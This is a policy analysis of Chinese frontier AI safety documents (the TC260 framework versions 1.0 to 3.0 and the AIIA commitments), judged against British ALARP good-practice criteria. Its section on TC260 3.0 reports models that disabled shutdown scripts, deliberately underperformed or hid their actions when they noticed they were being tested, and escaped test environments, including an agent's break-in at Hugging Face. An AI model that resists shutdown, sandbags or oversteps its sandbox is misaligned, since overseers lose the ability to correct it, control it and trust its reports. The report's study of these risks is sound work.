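# Chinese frameworks and commitments as sources of frontier AI safety practice

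## What counts as good practice, and who writes AI safety guidance in China

China has no general law on artificial intelligence. For the most severe risks, it instead has guidance documents written by public bodies, industry groups and laboratories. These documents set out how developers should keep AI systems from helping someone build a weapon, mounting cyberattacks, or escaping human control. They fall into three main families.

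- The **TC260 framework** is the AI Safety Governance Framework of TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity. The committee has issued a new version every September since 2024: 1.0, 2.0 and, in 2026, 3.0.
- The **AIIA commitments** are the AI Safety Commitments that the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a grouping of companies and research institutions, published in December 2024.
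- The **Shanghai framework** is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework of Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. Version 1.0 came out in July 2025 and version 2.0 in July 2026. ("Frontier" AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day.)

Two of the three have a version 2.0, so "Framework 2.0" on its own could mean either.

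Auditors, regulators and people who write safety cases need something to judge an AI developer against. A safety case is a structured written argument that a system is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. Whether Chinese documents can serve this purpose depends on what makes any document suitable for it, and older safety fields have worked on that question for decades.

### How safety regulators use good practice

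British safety law is unusually explicit about how much precaution is enough. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to reduce risks to their workers and to everyone else "so far as is reasonably practicable". Regulators usually call this reducing risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test goes back to a 1949 court case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. An employer may stop adding precautions only when the money, time or trouble the next one would take is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

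In the great majority of cases, inspectors from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, can decide by looking at existing good practice instead of doing that calculation afresh, according to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) defines good practice more narrowly than everyday usage does, as standards for controlling risk that HSE has judged to satisfy the law when someone applies them properly to a relevant case. HSE distinguishes this from best practice, which is usually above the legal minimum. It expects every duty holder (whoever the law makes responsible for the risk) to apply good practice as a minimum. A duty holder may choose another method, but must then show that the risk is no greater than good practice would have left.

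*Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) last updated in October 2025, ranks sources of good practice by the weight each would probably carry in court. Approved codes of practice come first because they have a special legal status. A court will find a defendant who ignored one at fault unless the defendant can prove compliance by other means. Guidance from the regulator comes next, followed by other written sources, including guidance from other government departments, national and international standards bodies, industry bodies and professional institutes. Unwritten but well-established industry practice comes last.

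Good practice has no legal basis of its own, as ONR tells its inspectors. It is a regulator's policy tool, and courts make the final decision. For novel or high risks, it is usually only a starting point. Where an accident could harm large numbers of people and existing good practice only partly covers the circumstances, HSE wants the duty holder to comply with whatever applies, then look for other ways to reduce the risk and take those that are reasonably practicable. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* warns inspectors of major-hazard sites that good practice may not exist for some hazards, or may be too narrow in scope. For example, it says that most guidance for onshore industries deals poorly with risks to the public. Frontier AI is novel, and the severe harms at issue would fall mostly on the public. On this reasoning, even a very good document on AI risk could set a minimum standard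 for a developer, but could not show that the developer had done enough.

HSE (2025) is reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, which date from 2001 with minor updates in 2003, and has archived the old versions. But ONR's newer guide keeps the same logic, and the logic is the part that applies to AI. It suggests four questions to ask about any document offered as good practice.

*Is it specific?* HSE recognises a practice only if it can be specified clearly and is in a form that clearly defines its scope and when it is relevant. For an AI developer, a document is specific to the extent that it states who must do what, when, and to what measurable standard, so that an outsider could check.

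*Is it independent?* This question is not on HSE's list, probably because in the British system the regulator decides what counts as good practice, and the regulator is not the duty holder. Where industry guidance differs from ONR's view, ONR expects to record the difference where possible and to seek alignment. A document used across borders has no regulator in that role, so its reader has to ask how independent the people who write and check its requirements are of the developers it binds and of governments with a stake in the result.

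HSE's definition of good practice requires recognition by someone with authority. A document without that recognition may give sensible advice and still not meet the definition.

An unwritten practice can count as good practice if a whole sector has established it. Conversely, a written standard that no developer follows seems to be weak evidence of what careful developers do, however well drafted it is.

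A document can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another. For example, a laboratory can write precise thresholds that no authority endorses, and the principles a government endorses can be too vague to check.

### From laws to laboratory frameworks

A Chinese document's authority depends first on what kind of instrument it is. The table lists these kinds from most to least binding.

| Instrument | Example in AI | Force |
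|---|---|---|
| Law | AI provision in the amended Cybersecurity Law | Binding in principle, but this provision adds no duties for developers |
| Ministry-level rule | Measures on human-like AI companions (April 2026) | Binding |
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI-generated content | Binding |
| Recommended standard (GB/T) | Three standards for generative AI (2025) | Voluntary; the state encourages adoption |
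| Technical committee guidance | **TC260 framework** | Voluntary; regulators may measure companies against it |
| Industry pledge | **AIIA commitments** | Voluntary promise by the signatories |
| Laboratory framework | **Shanghai framework** | Voluntary for any developer that adopts it |

All three families sit in the bottom half. Activity in the top half mostly concerns other matters. The legislature placed the new AI provision in the Cybersecurity Law's chapter on support and promotion. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reads the provision as a policy signal, typical of a strategy of writing AI into existing laws rather than passing a separate one. Scholars keep proposing a separate law, and Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* counts a group at Nanjing University as the third to do so. The same issue covers the rules on AI companions, which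 ban virtual partner services for minors and require parental consent for children under 14. These requirements have little to do with catastrophic risk.

Article 2 of the Standardization Law distinguishes mandatory standards, which "must be implemented", from recommended ones, whose adoption the state "encourages", in AppInChina's English translation. Only national standards can be mandatory. Companies may not make, sell, import or provide products and services that fail a mandatory standard, according to China Justice Observer's summary of the law. Of the four standards on generative AI that took effect in 2025, only the one on content labelling is mandatory, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *TC260 National AI Standards* (2026).

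China is drafting two more mandatory standards, according to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026), a report from an office that follows Chinese standards work for European bodies. One covers AI companions, and the drafters expect it to be approved in April 2027. The other covers AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks by operating other software. The agent standard comes closest to addressing the severe risks. Its draft provisions include human intervention in high-risk operations, continuous monitoring and emergency shutdown. Some of those involved object that "intelligent agent" has no settled definition and that binding rules this early could hold the technology back.

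Guidance can lose its references to severe risks as it is developed into a national standard. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of Chinese institutions that do work similar to the British and American AI safety institutes, describes one example. In February 2024, TC260 issued technical guidance on testing generative AI that encouraged companies to consider "long-term risks" such as deception and self-improvement, but included no tests for them. When the committee began turning the guidance into a national standard, which carries more authority, the draft omitted that language. This is only one case, but it is a reason not to assume that what appears in guidance will later bind developers.

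Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call version 2.0 of the TC260 framework nonbinding and compare it to the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards institute NIST. But they think China will probably turn such guidance into binding standards and rules much faster than the United States does. TC260's record supports this view. It published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement version 1.0 within about four months of releasing it, and called for drafters of a formal standard on grading AI risks ten days after releasing version 2.0.

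Guidance can also have some force before any of that happens. Wen Yuheng, a scholar of AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, discussed version 3.0 in a broadcast interview, reposted as 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Wen agreed that the framework is not mandatory, but called it a ruler that regulators can hold up against a company. This is one academic's reading, not a statement of enforcement policy. If regulators do use it that way, the TC260 framework works rather like the official guidance in second place on ONR's list. Otherwise it belongs one step lower, with the publications of standards bodies and the AIIA commitments, which come from an industry body. The Shanghai framework is harder to place, because none of ONR's categories obviously covers a document by one laboratory and one civil society organisation.

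### The bodies behind the documents

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the strongest of the regulators involved. It runs online censorship and reviews generative AI products before companies may offer them to the public. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, CAC would probably make the decision if China ever blocked a model on safety grounds.

TC260 formally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China, but Sheehan and Singer describe it as an organisation under CAC, which is probably the more informative description for AI. CAC guided the work on the TC260 framework. The national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT, which is also under CAC, released version 2.0 jointly with TC260. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists CAC's data and technology centre among the drafters of version 3.0, along with research institutes and companies. Alibaba and Huawei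 appear in the acknowledgements of version 2.0.

In spring 2026 TC260 set up an AI working group, WG9. It has 89 member organisations, and SESEC lists the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell and Siemens among them. The chair is Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the vice-chairs come from CNCERT, from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, from a state centre that evaluates information security, and from CAICT.

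CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, answers to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, a different part of the state. It is a think tank that has also tested AI systems for companies since 2018, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that it has invited Chinese companies to register for this year's round. CAICT runs the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) as its secretariat, and its president, Yu Xiaohui, is the alliance's secretary-general. The AIIA commitments are therefore an industry pledge made through an alliance that a state institute runs.

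The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of other countries, and is not a regulator. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that it was a network of existing institutions, with Tsinghua University at its core and CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory among its members. Its main job was to represent China abroad. It did not test models itself, although some of its members did, and its exact relationship to the government was unclear. 汪 (2025), in *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布*, reported that Yu led the release of an expanded version of the AIIA commitments at CnAISDA's session of the World AI Conference in July 2025, together with representatives of Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Laboratory and others.

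Shanghai AI Laboratory both builds and tests AI. Its stated purpose is to support the Chinese AI industry and produce technical breakthroughs, and it maintains OpenCompass, a widely used platform for evaluating models. Concordia AI is the only organisation here that is not part of the state or closely tied to it, but it does work with state bodies, and in 2024 it joined CAICT in collecting examples of good frontier safety practice. It also publishes much of the English-language reporting on AI safety in China, including the three newsletters cited above, so readers of that reporting are often relying on a co-author of the Shanghai framework.

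### One word for safety and security

English-speaking specialists usually separate safety, which is about a system causing harm, from security, which is about protecting systems or countries from attackers. Mandarin uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both, and translators render it differently. The official English title of the TC260 framework has "Safety", yet China Daily (2024), a state newspaper, introduced version 1.0 as a framework on AI "security". The July 2025 expansion of the AIIA commitments has *anquan* once in its Chinese title and "Security and Safety" in its English one. ChinAI's translator writes "Safety/Security". The best English translation can even change within a sentence. The preface to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) contrasts AI *anquan* with network *anquan* and data *anquan*, where an English version would naturally begin with "safety" and end with "security".

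*Anquan* is a broader concept than either "safety" or "security". Under "inherent safety risks", TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists both models that deceive their evaluators or hide their abilities and the risk that other countries' export controls will cut off the supply of chips. The China scholar Matt Sheehan has argued that the party's call for AI to be *anquan*, reliable and controllable has historically been mainly about national security and sovereign control over the technology.

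Test results have the same problem. CAICT's evaluation platform, Fangsheng, scores models on gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality". *Chinese AISI Counterparts* found only a few elements that might bear on loss of control, such as a test for whether a model appeals for rights of its own. A good *anquan* score may therefore show very little about catastrophic risk. Someone who skips a TC260 document because its English title contains "security" could also miss a requirement for emergency shutdown. It is safer to check which hazard each requirement addresses than to rely on the label.

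## Reading the TC260 framework: what versions 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 ask of developers

All three versions of TC260's framework have the same structure. Each begins with principles, then classifies the risks of AI and gives technical countermeasures for them. These are followed by "comprehensive governance measures" and then safety guidelines for the people who build, run and use AI systems.

The countermeasures and guidelines are the parts of the framework to use for developer practice. The governance measures describe what "we" should do, and in most cases "we" can only mean the state. In TC260 1.0, these measures include registering AI systems, writing rules on labelling, and training more AI safety specialists. Citing one of these as a developer's duty misreads the document.

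| | TC260 1.0 (September 2024) | TC260 2.0 (September 2025) | TC260 3.0 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk classes | Inherent, application | Inherent, application, derivative | The same three, with new headings for agents, embodied AI and cyberattack |
| Guidelines arranged by | Role | Stage in the system's life | Stage in the system's life |
| Risk grading | A proposal to grade AI systems | Three factors, five levels | The same three factors, with principles in an appendix |
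| Other additions | – | Principles for trustworthy AI | A risk management framework for agents |

### TC260 1.0: risks and roles

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists 26 risks. Thirteen are inherent to the technology, arising from its models, its data, and the chips and software it runs on. The other thirteen arise when people apply it. Much of the list covers bias, leaked data and made-up answers, but three entries concern severe harm. AI could make cyberattacks easier, and it could help non-experts design and obtain nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. In the future it might also acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from people. TC260 classifies this last risk under ethics, along with discrimination and changing views on employment and fertility.

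Ten of the guidelines are for model developers, ten for service providers, nine for users in key sectors such as government and critical infrastructure, and six for ordinary users. A developer should test for safety regularly, set the objectives and scope of each test beforehand, write a detailed report, and be able to roll back a commercial product to an earlier version. A service provider should monitor risks in real time and report incidents to the authorities promptly. Users in key sectors should be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident.

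This arrangement is clear about who should act but vague about timing and thresholds. "Regularly" could mean every month or every two years, and TC260 sets no deadline for a "prompt" report. One governance measure would register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached "a certain threshold", but it gives no figure.

### TC260 2.0: derivative risks and the life cycle

In 2025, TC260 added a class for derivative risks, which are the wider effects of AI use on society and the environment. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* gives job replacement, pressure on energy supplies and threats to education as examples. Version 1.0 had already mentioned upheaval in employment under ethical risks. The official text of that version has two classes of risk, although Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI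 Risks* describes it as having three.

TC260 also reorganised the guidelines in version 2.0, listing them by stage of a system's life (research and development, deployment, operation, and use) instead of by role. Geopolitechs counts more than 30 measures across the four stages, such as checking third-party tools for vulnerabilities before deployment and keeping logs during operation. Geopolitechs calls version 1.0 a declaration and version 2.0 an instruction manual. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) similarly describes a shift from a static list of risks to governance over the full life cycle.

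SESEC expects the new arrangement to leave fewer gaps, but it also makes responsibility harder to assign, because several organisations can share one stage. A laboratory may train a model, a second company may adapt it and a third may run the service. TC260 seems to have noticed the problem. In January 2026 it published *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a draft practice guide to the general safety of AI applications in any industry. The draft tells its users to identify, for every stage, which organisation is building or deploying the system and which is running it, to name the person with primary responsibility for safety, and to keep records of key decisions, such as the choice of model and data sources.

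TC260 2.0 goes well beyond version 1.0 on severe risks. According to Sheehan and Singer, it contains perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training a modern model inevitably takes in knowledge with both civilian and weapons uses. It warns that extremists might obtain such knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. A new appendix on trustworthy AI puts human control first among its principles, with people keeping "the final decision-making authority". Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote an official explainer, named the attention to extreme risks as one of the most important changes.

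TC260 2.0 also contains what Sheehan and Singer call the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, modify and run. Flaws in such a model can spread to everything built on it, and criminals can retrain it for their own purposes. The framework's only countermeasure is that assessment of how flaws spread "should be strengthened". Sheehan and Singer understandably find this unsatisfying. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights would learn of the risk but not which findings should stop the release.

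### TC260 3.0: agents, cyberattack and self-improvement

By September 2026, TC260 was describing severe risks partly through incidents that had already happened. It cited industry reports of models that altered or disabled a shutdown script to continue a task. Other models noticed they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Some broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores.

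TC260 names no companies, but the last case closely resembles one from July 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, says that break-in set off the latest debate about AI safety. Two years earlier, TC260 had listed loss of control only as a risk "in the future".

In the preface, TC260 explains the change of emphasis by saying that AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks. It also describes what the English text calls a "self-accelerating trend", in which models improve themselves and each improvement helps with the next. TC260 says whether this could outrun human control needs attention and vigilance. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported on the day of the release that Chinese policymakers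 had been preparing for some of the same risks that Anthropic's researchers were warning about.

Agents now have their own heading among the application risks. An agent may misuse its permissions, misunderstand its task, call a tool that an attacker has tampered with, or act on corrupted memories. Embodied AI, meaning robots and other systems with a physical body, has another heading, which covers risks ranging from misread sensors to failures that spread through a group of machines. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explained that the headings are separate because what agents do in virtual space now has tangible effects in the real world.

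Under a third heading, cyberattack, TC260 distinguishes two hazards. In the first, a person uses AI to attack someone. In the second, an agent with a legitimate task breaks the rules while pursuing it and launches an attack that nobody asked for. Screening users and blocking malicious requests addresses only the first hazard, so developers need different safeguards for the second.

TC260 3.0 is also more balanced about open and closed models than one might expect, and describes safety problems with both. The developer of a closed model designs its safety mechanisms alone, so users and outsiders cannot easily audit or adjust them. Anyone can weaken or remove the safety mechanisms of an open model, and its developer cannot repair every copy.

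The framework now splits loss of control across three classes of risk. It places the general possibility that AI escapes human control under derivative risks, deceiving evaluators and refusing instructions under inherent risks, and autonomous cyberattack under application risks. A safety case that covered only the derivative risks would miss most of the concrete behaviour.

The principles have also changed. TC260 1.0 promised timely measures against threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights. TC260 3.0 adds threats to human survival and development. Its opening statement of principles also calls for research into consensus criteria for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. This is a significant request from a Chinese standards committee, but it does not yet give developers any criteria to comply with.

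Anyone assessing an agent against the current version should start with its second appendix, the agent risk management framework. It is nine pages long in Chinese, three times the length of the appendix on grading.

### Grading one system

TC260 1.0 proposed grading AI systems by their features, functions and uses. TC260 2.0 turned this into a method for grading risk by the application scenario, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use. SESEC lists the five grades as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious risk. TC260 3.0 keeps these three factors and says that countermeasures should match the grade.

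Under TC260's draft guide, an organisation first identifies the system's risks, using the classes in TC260 2.0, and then grades the system. Next it assesses the "safety capability maturity" of every organisation that builds, deploys or runs the system. Each needs a maturity level at least as high as the system's grade, and any that falls short must improve or be replaced.

Suppose a company builds a research assistant for biologists on a large general-purpose model. The assistant searches the literature, plans experiments and runs analysis software, and 300 university laboratories use it.

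| Factor | What the grader knows | What the grader still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Application scenario | Biology research in universities | A rule on whether this is ordinary research or a sensitive field |
| Level of intelligence | Plans several steps ahead and operates software | A test score that separates one level from the next |
| Scale of use | 300 laboratories | The number of users at which the grade goes up |

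One grader might decide that the small user base and academic setting outweigh the assistant's abilities, and call the risk moderate. Another might grade by the most worrying factor and call it major. The draft guide doesn't settle which grade is right, because its only instruction is to judge the factors together. Moderate is the second of the five levels and major is the fourth, so a supplier at the third level of maturity could keep its contract if the risk is graded moderate but lose it if the risk is graded major.

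The missing numbers are partly deliberate. Sheehan and Singer call the method "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic" and note that TC260 wants each sector's regulator to adapt it. A transport regulator can presumably set better limits for driving systems than a cybersecurity committee can, but it is not obvious which regulator would do this for the biology assistant. A national standard on grading should eventually help. The draft guide mentions one without a reference number, though it gives the numbers of other standards, which suggests the grading standard was still unpublished in January 2026.

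Adding numbers to the grading method would not by itself fix how it treats scale. A biased or unreliable system usually does more harm when it has more users, but with weapons a single malicious user may be enough. If small scale lowers the grade, the method will tend to underrate a specialised tool with a few hundred expert users, which may be the kind of system that needs the most care.

The national standard will grade applications, and one model can support thousands of them. The model behind the biology assistant might also power a homework helper with a low grade. Neither grade would help a frontier developer much in deciding whether the model itself is safe to release.

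Under the draft guide, the organisation should repeat its safety tests every year and whenever monitoring shows a small change in risk. After a serious incident, or a significant change in any of the three factors, it should check whether the safety design still works and return to the planning stage if it does not. An outsider can verify an annual test, but the organisation again decides whether a move from 300 laboratories to 900 is "significant".

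### What a developer should do about three severe risks

The instructions on severe risks in the first two versions are short, so this section goes through each one. According to Xinhua, TC260 adjusted its countermeasures in version 3.0, so the wording below shows how the framework developed and is not a substitute for the current text.

On weapons, TC260 1.0 tells developers to select training data "strictly" to exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It also tells them to remove features "that might be abused" and improve their ability to "trace the end use" of their systems. TC260 2.0 repeats the training data instruction almost word for word.

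These are sensible precautions, and the first is more concrete than most of the framework. But TC260 1.0 has no list of what counts as sensitive, and a great deal of the relevant biology is also ordinary medical research. Filtering also does nothing about the retrieval problem that TC260 itself raised in version 2.0, since a model can look up what its developer kept out of the training data. The more direct check would be to test what the finished model can help someone do. TC260 1.0 asks for safety tests in general, but not for this one, and it names no result that should stop a release. (Several Western companies do tie their safeguards to such results.)

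Version 1.0 is weakest on cyberattacks. A table at the end of the document matches each risk with its countermeasures, and the entry for abuse in cyberattacks lists only one technical measure, a mechanism to keep a model from being "interfered and tampered" with. This protects the model from attackers but does little for the people whom a user might attack with the model's help. The entry on misuse of dual-use technology also covers cyber weapons and offers better measures, which are removing features and tracing end use.

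TC260 3.0 has a much better account of how an autonomous attack happens. It describes an agent that has network access and can run programs. If the constraints on the agent's behaviour, the isolation of its test environment and the real-time monitoring are all inadequate, faulty reasoning can lead directly to real operations. An engineer could derive a decent set of safeguards from this account, but it describes a risk, so an auditor could not cite it as an instruction.

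On loss of control, TC260 1.0 calls for "high-efficient emergency management and control measures", but only for AI systems in key sectors. TC260 2.0 is more specific and suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations, as quoted by Sheehan and Singer. TC260's draft guide goes further and calls on organisations to plan for one-click takeover by a human, a return to an earlier version and emergency shutdown. Systems that interact with people in physical space should also have a way to be switched off easily by hand.

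These mechanisms are some of the most useful requirements in the TC260 documents because an outsider could check whether they exist, but checking that they would work is harder. The models in TC260 3.0's examples avoided shutdown by changing the script meant to carry it out. A developer could install a one-click control, demonstrate it on a cooperative model and satisfy the wording of the requirement. The draft guide specifies tests for generated content, control of physical devices and major decisions, but none of them checks whether a model would interfere with its own shutdown.

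### How guidance hardens into duty

Labelling is the clearest case of the framework's advice becoming binding. In September 2024, TC260 1.0 called for standards and regulations on labelling AI output, with both visible and hidden labels. A year later, China had a mandatory labelling standard and government measures on labelling. By January 2026, TC260's draft guide told operators of services that can spread public opinion to meet both, and referred them to a website about labelling services.

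This may be weaker evidence of the framework's influence than it seems. The government may already have been preparing a labelling rule, in which case TC260 1.0 announced the rule but did not cause it. Labelling also fits the long-standing priority of controlling politically sensitive content, which Sheehan and Singer identify as the main force behind China's binding AI rules so far, with privacy, discrimination and employment as lesser factors. They do not expect that to change, so the passages on weapons or loss of control may not become binding as quickly.

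The grading method is advancing more slowly. It appeared in TC260 2.0, and the draft guide has since built a procedure around it. The guide also takes its definitions of "agent", "data poisoning" and "adversarial attack" from TC260 2.0. Borrowed definitions like these are one way a nonbinding document shapes later standards. The guide is itself only a draft of recommended practice, so the method remains voluntary for now.

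Other parts of the framework are voluntary in form only, because the law already requires the same thing. TC260 1.0 tells developers to follow the rules on personal information, cross-border data transfers and export controls. The draft guide cites as its basis the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, along with government rules on generative AI services, labelling, recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. Almost all of these duties concern data and content, and much less law supports the instructions on severe risks. The nearest thing to an exception is the mandatory standard on agents, which is still a draft.

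Some TC260 documents set precise requirements. GB/T 45654-2025, one of the recommended standards from 2025, sets basic security requirements for generative AI services. It grew out of TC260-003, the testing guidance that TC260 issued in February 2024. Under that guidance, a provider needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Human reviewers had to put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of its answers had to be acceptable. The model had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it ought to answer. Figures can change between guidance and standard, so an auditor should take the current values from the published standard.

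The framework lacks numbers like these. With them, two auditors using the same test bank on the same model should reach roughly the same result, and a provider knows in advance what it has to achieve. The limit on refusing harmless questions is useful because without it a provider could pass by making the model refuse nearly everything.

TC260's draft guide refers to GB/T 45654-2025 for choosing training data, testing generated content and monitoring a live service. The content tests look for illegal and harmful material, misleading or inaccurate statements, and tampering. A 90% pass rate may be reasonable for those tests, but it would be a very poor standard for help with biological weapons, because someone who kept asking could get real help from a model that failed one time in ten. The standard's figures should therefore not carry over to severe risks, although they show that the committee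 knows how to write a checkable requirement.

In one place, the draft guide cites the data annotation standard as GB/T 45652-2025, but its reference list gives the number as GB/T 45674-2025.

### Does it matter that the framework is voluntary?

Everyone seems to agree that the framework is not binding. A developer could disregard all of TC260 3.0 and face no penalty under the framework itself, so a sceptic can fairly ask why an assessor should hold anyone to it.

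One reason to comply is that regulators may use the framework, which Wen described in September 2026 as a ruler for them. The English version in China Daily calls it a "benchmark" and says that regulators "may follow" it in overseeing AI products and businesses. Both the Chinese and English versions describe what regulators could do, and Wen gives no example of a regulator who has done it. The interview's second reason is that companies that adopt the recommendations will win their users' trust. That works only if users can find out which companies have adopted them.

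Other remarks by officials make Wen's reading more plausible. In China Central Television's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described an assessment system that combines companies' own assessments, checks by third parties, and reviews and spot checks by regulators. The academy helped to draft version 3.0. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei of CAC's data and technology centre said that China urgently needs regular professional testing for contaminated training data, for back doors in open-source components and for the strength of safety guardrails. These remarks suggest that regulators do mean to check, but that some of the tests they would need are not yet in place.

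The framework's intended audience also matters, because if TC260 wrote it mainly to impress foreigners, it would be poor evidence of what Chinese regulators expect at home. Thorbecke takes the English edition of version 3.0 as a clear sign that it is aimed at Western audiences. But the first two versions also came out in English, and Sheehan and Singer still concluded that version 2.0 was mostly for domestic use. They point out that TC260 released it during China's cybersecurity week, although a UN General Assembly meeting was only a week away, and that the framework has previously led to domestic standards. Their argument seems stronger, and version 3.0 also came out during cybersecurity week.

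The sceptic's objection also applies to British safety guidance, which is not compulsory in itself but still has force because a general legal duty backs it. The Chinese case is weaker because developers there have no equivalent duty to reduce catastrophic risk for the framework to spell out.

A regulator that assesses a company against the framework also needs the power to act on the result. CAC has that power over public generative AI products because it reviews them before launch. Its power is less clear over models that a company uses only internally, or models whose weights others have already downloaded. In the version of Wen's interview reposted by 华侨网, the interviewer said that TC260 3.0 sets out prohibited acts in downloading and using open-source models. Because the framework is voluntary, enforcing those prohibitions would require some other rule.

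The wording of the first two versions gives an inspector reasonable grounds to find that a developer had no emergency shutdown, had never tested its model for safety, or had made no attempt to keep weapons data out of training. Those would be serious findings. But the wording sets no measurable standard for how much of each is enough, so even a regulator with full powers would struggle to show that a developer who had done a little of each had done too little.

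## Reading the industry commitments of December 2024 and their 2025 expansion

Companies chose to sign the AIIA commitments, whereas a developer in China can ignore the TC260 framework without breaking a promise. An assessor who finds that a signatory never tested its model can therefore fault the company for breaking its own promise, whether or not any regulator recognises that promise as good practice.

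The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) has a preamble and six commitments of a few sentences each. The signatories accept "the oversight of all stakeholders" and promise to keep improving, but they do not agree to any deadline, reporting format or penalty.

### What a signatory would have to show

The alliance did not specify what would prove compliance, so an auditor has to work out what to ask for.

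Under Commitment I, on organisation, a company promises to appoint a leader responsible for AI safety and security, set up a specialised team, and manage risk throughout development and deployment. It could prove most of this with a letter of appointment, an organisation chart and risk assessments dated at each stage of a real model's development. It also promises "appropriate" safety measures for open-source releases, and the natural evidence for these is a completed checklist from an actual release.

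The hardest part of Commitment I to check is the promise to set "realistic safety risk baselines". An outsider could establish that a company had no baseline, but would struggle to show that a baseline was too low. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* gives some idea of what a baseline might contain. On compliance, it advises companies to set safety goals and cites Alibaba's, which cover personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. On frontier risks, it advises them to decide how much risk they will accept and cites OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which it describes as allowing the release only of models at medium risk or below. Either kind of baseline would probably satisfy Commitment I, so an auditor should ask to see a signatory's baseline and find out whether it has ever affected a release. CAICT is also leading work on an industry standard for managing AI risk, which may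 eventually supply some of the missing detail.

Under Commitment II, red teams (experts who attack a model to find its weaknesses) test each model before the company releases or updates it. The evidence would be a report, dated before the release, that gives the methods, the results and what the company changed in response. Taken literally, testing every update is demanding, but the commitment does not define a failing result. The priorities for large models are general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in fields such as education, healthcare, finance and law. They do not include weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A company may test for more, but it could fully keep the commitment without checking whether its model helps people make a pathogen.

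Commitments III and IV cover ordinary information security and are the easiest to audit. For data, a signatory would need a written protection policy, records of how it detects and handles data poisoning (the planting of corrupt examples in training data), and proof that it encrypts operational data and restricts access to it. An auditor could also try to make the model reveal another customer's documents. For infrastructure, the company would need penetration test reports, an incident plan that assigns responsibilities, and a review after each incident. The same controls could help prevent theft of a model's weights, but neither commitment mentions weights.

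Commitment V requires companies to inform the public about a model's capabilities, suitable uses, limitations and risks, so outsiders can check much of it without the company's cooperation. The company's model documentation and service agreements should contain all of this information. In the bilingual text of 2025, the Chinese wording is stricter than the English. It commits companies to "publicly disclose" (公开披露) a model's functions and limitations, while the English commits them to "provide clear information". Neither version requires them to publish test results.

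Commitment VI comes closest to addressing loss of control. Signatories promise to research risks in frontier applications such as agents and embodied AI, including "uncontrollable elements", and to share their findings with the public. Published research would be evidence that a company had kept this promise, though one paper might be enough. The commitment does not require a company to change what it releases, even if it finds that its agents are uncontrollable.

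### Who signed, and who did not

Seventeen companies signed at first.

- Large technology groups: Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine
- Model start-ups: DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI
- Older AI companies: SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek and 4Paradigm
- Security and telecoms: 360, China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary

The English copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, translates some company names literally. DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest", 01.AI as "Zero One Everything" and MiniMax as "Xiyu", so a search for the usual names would miss all three.

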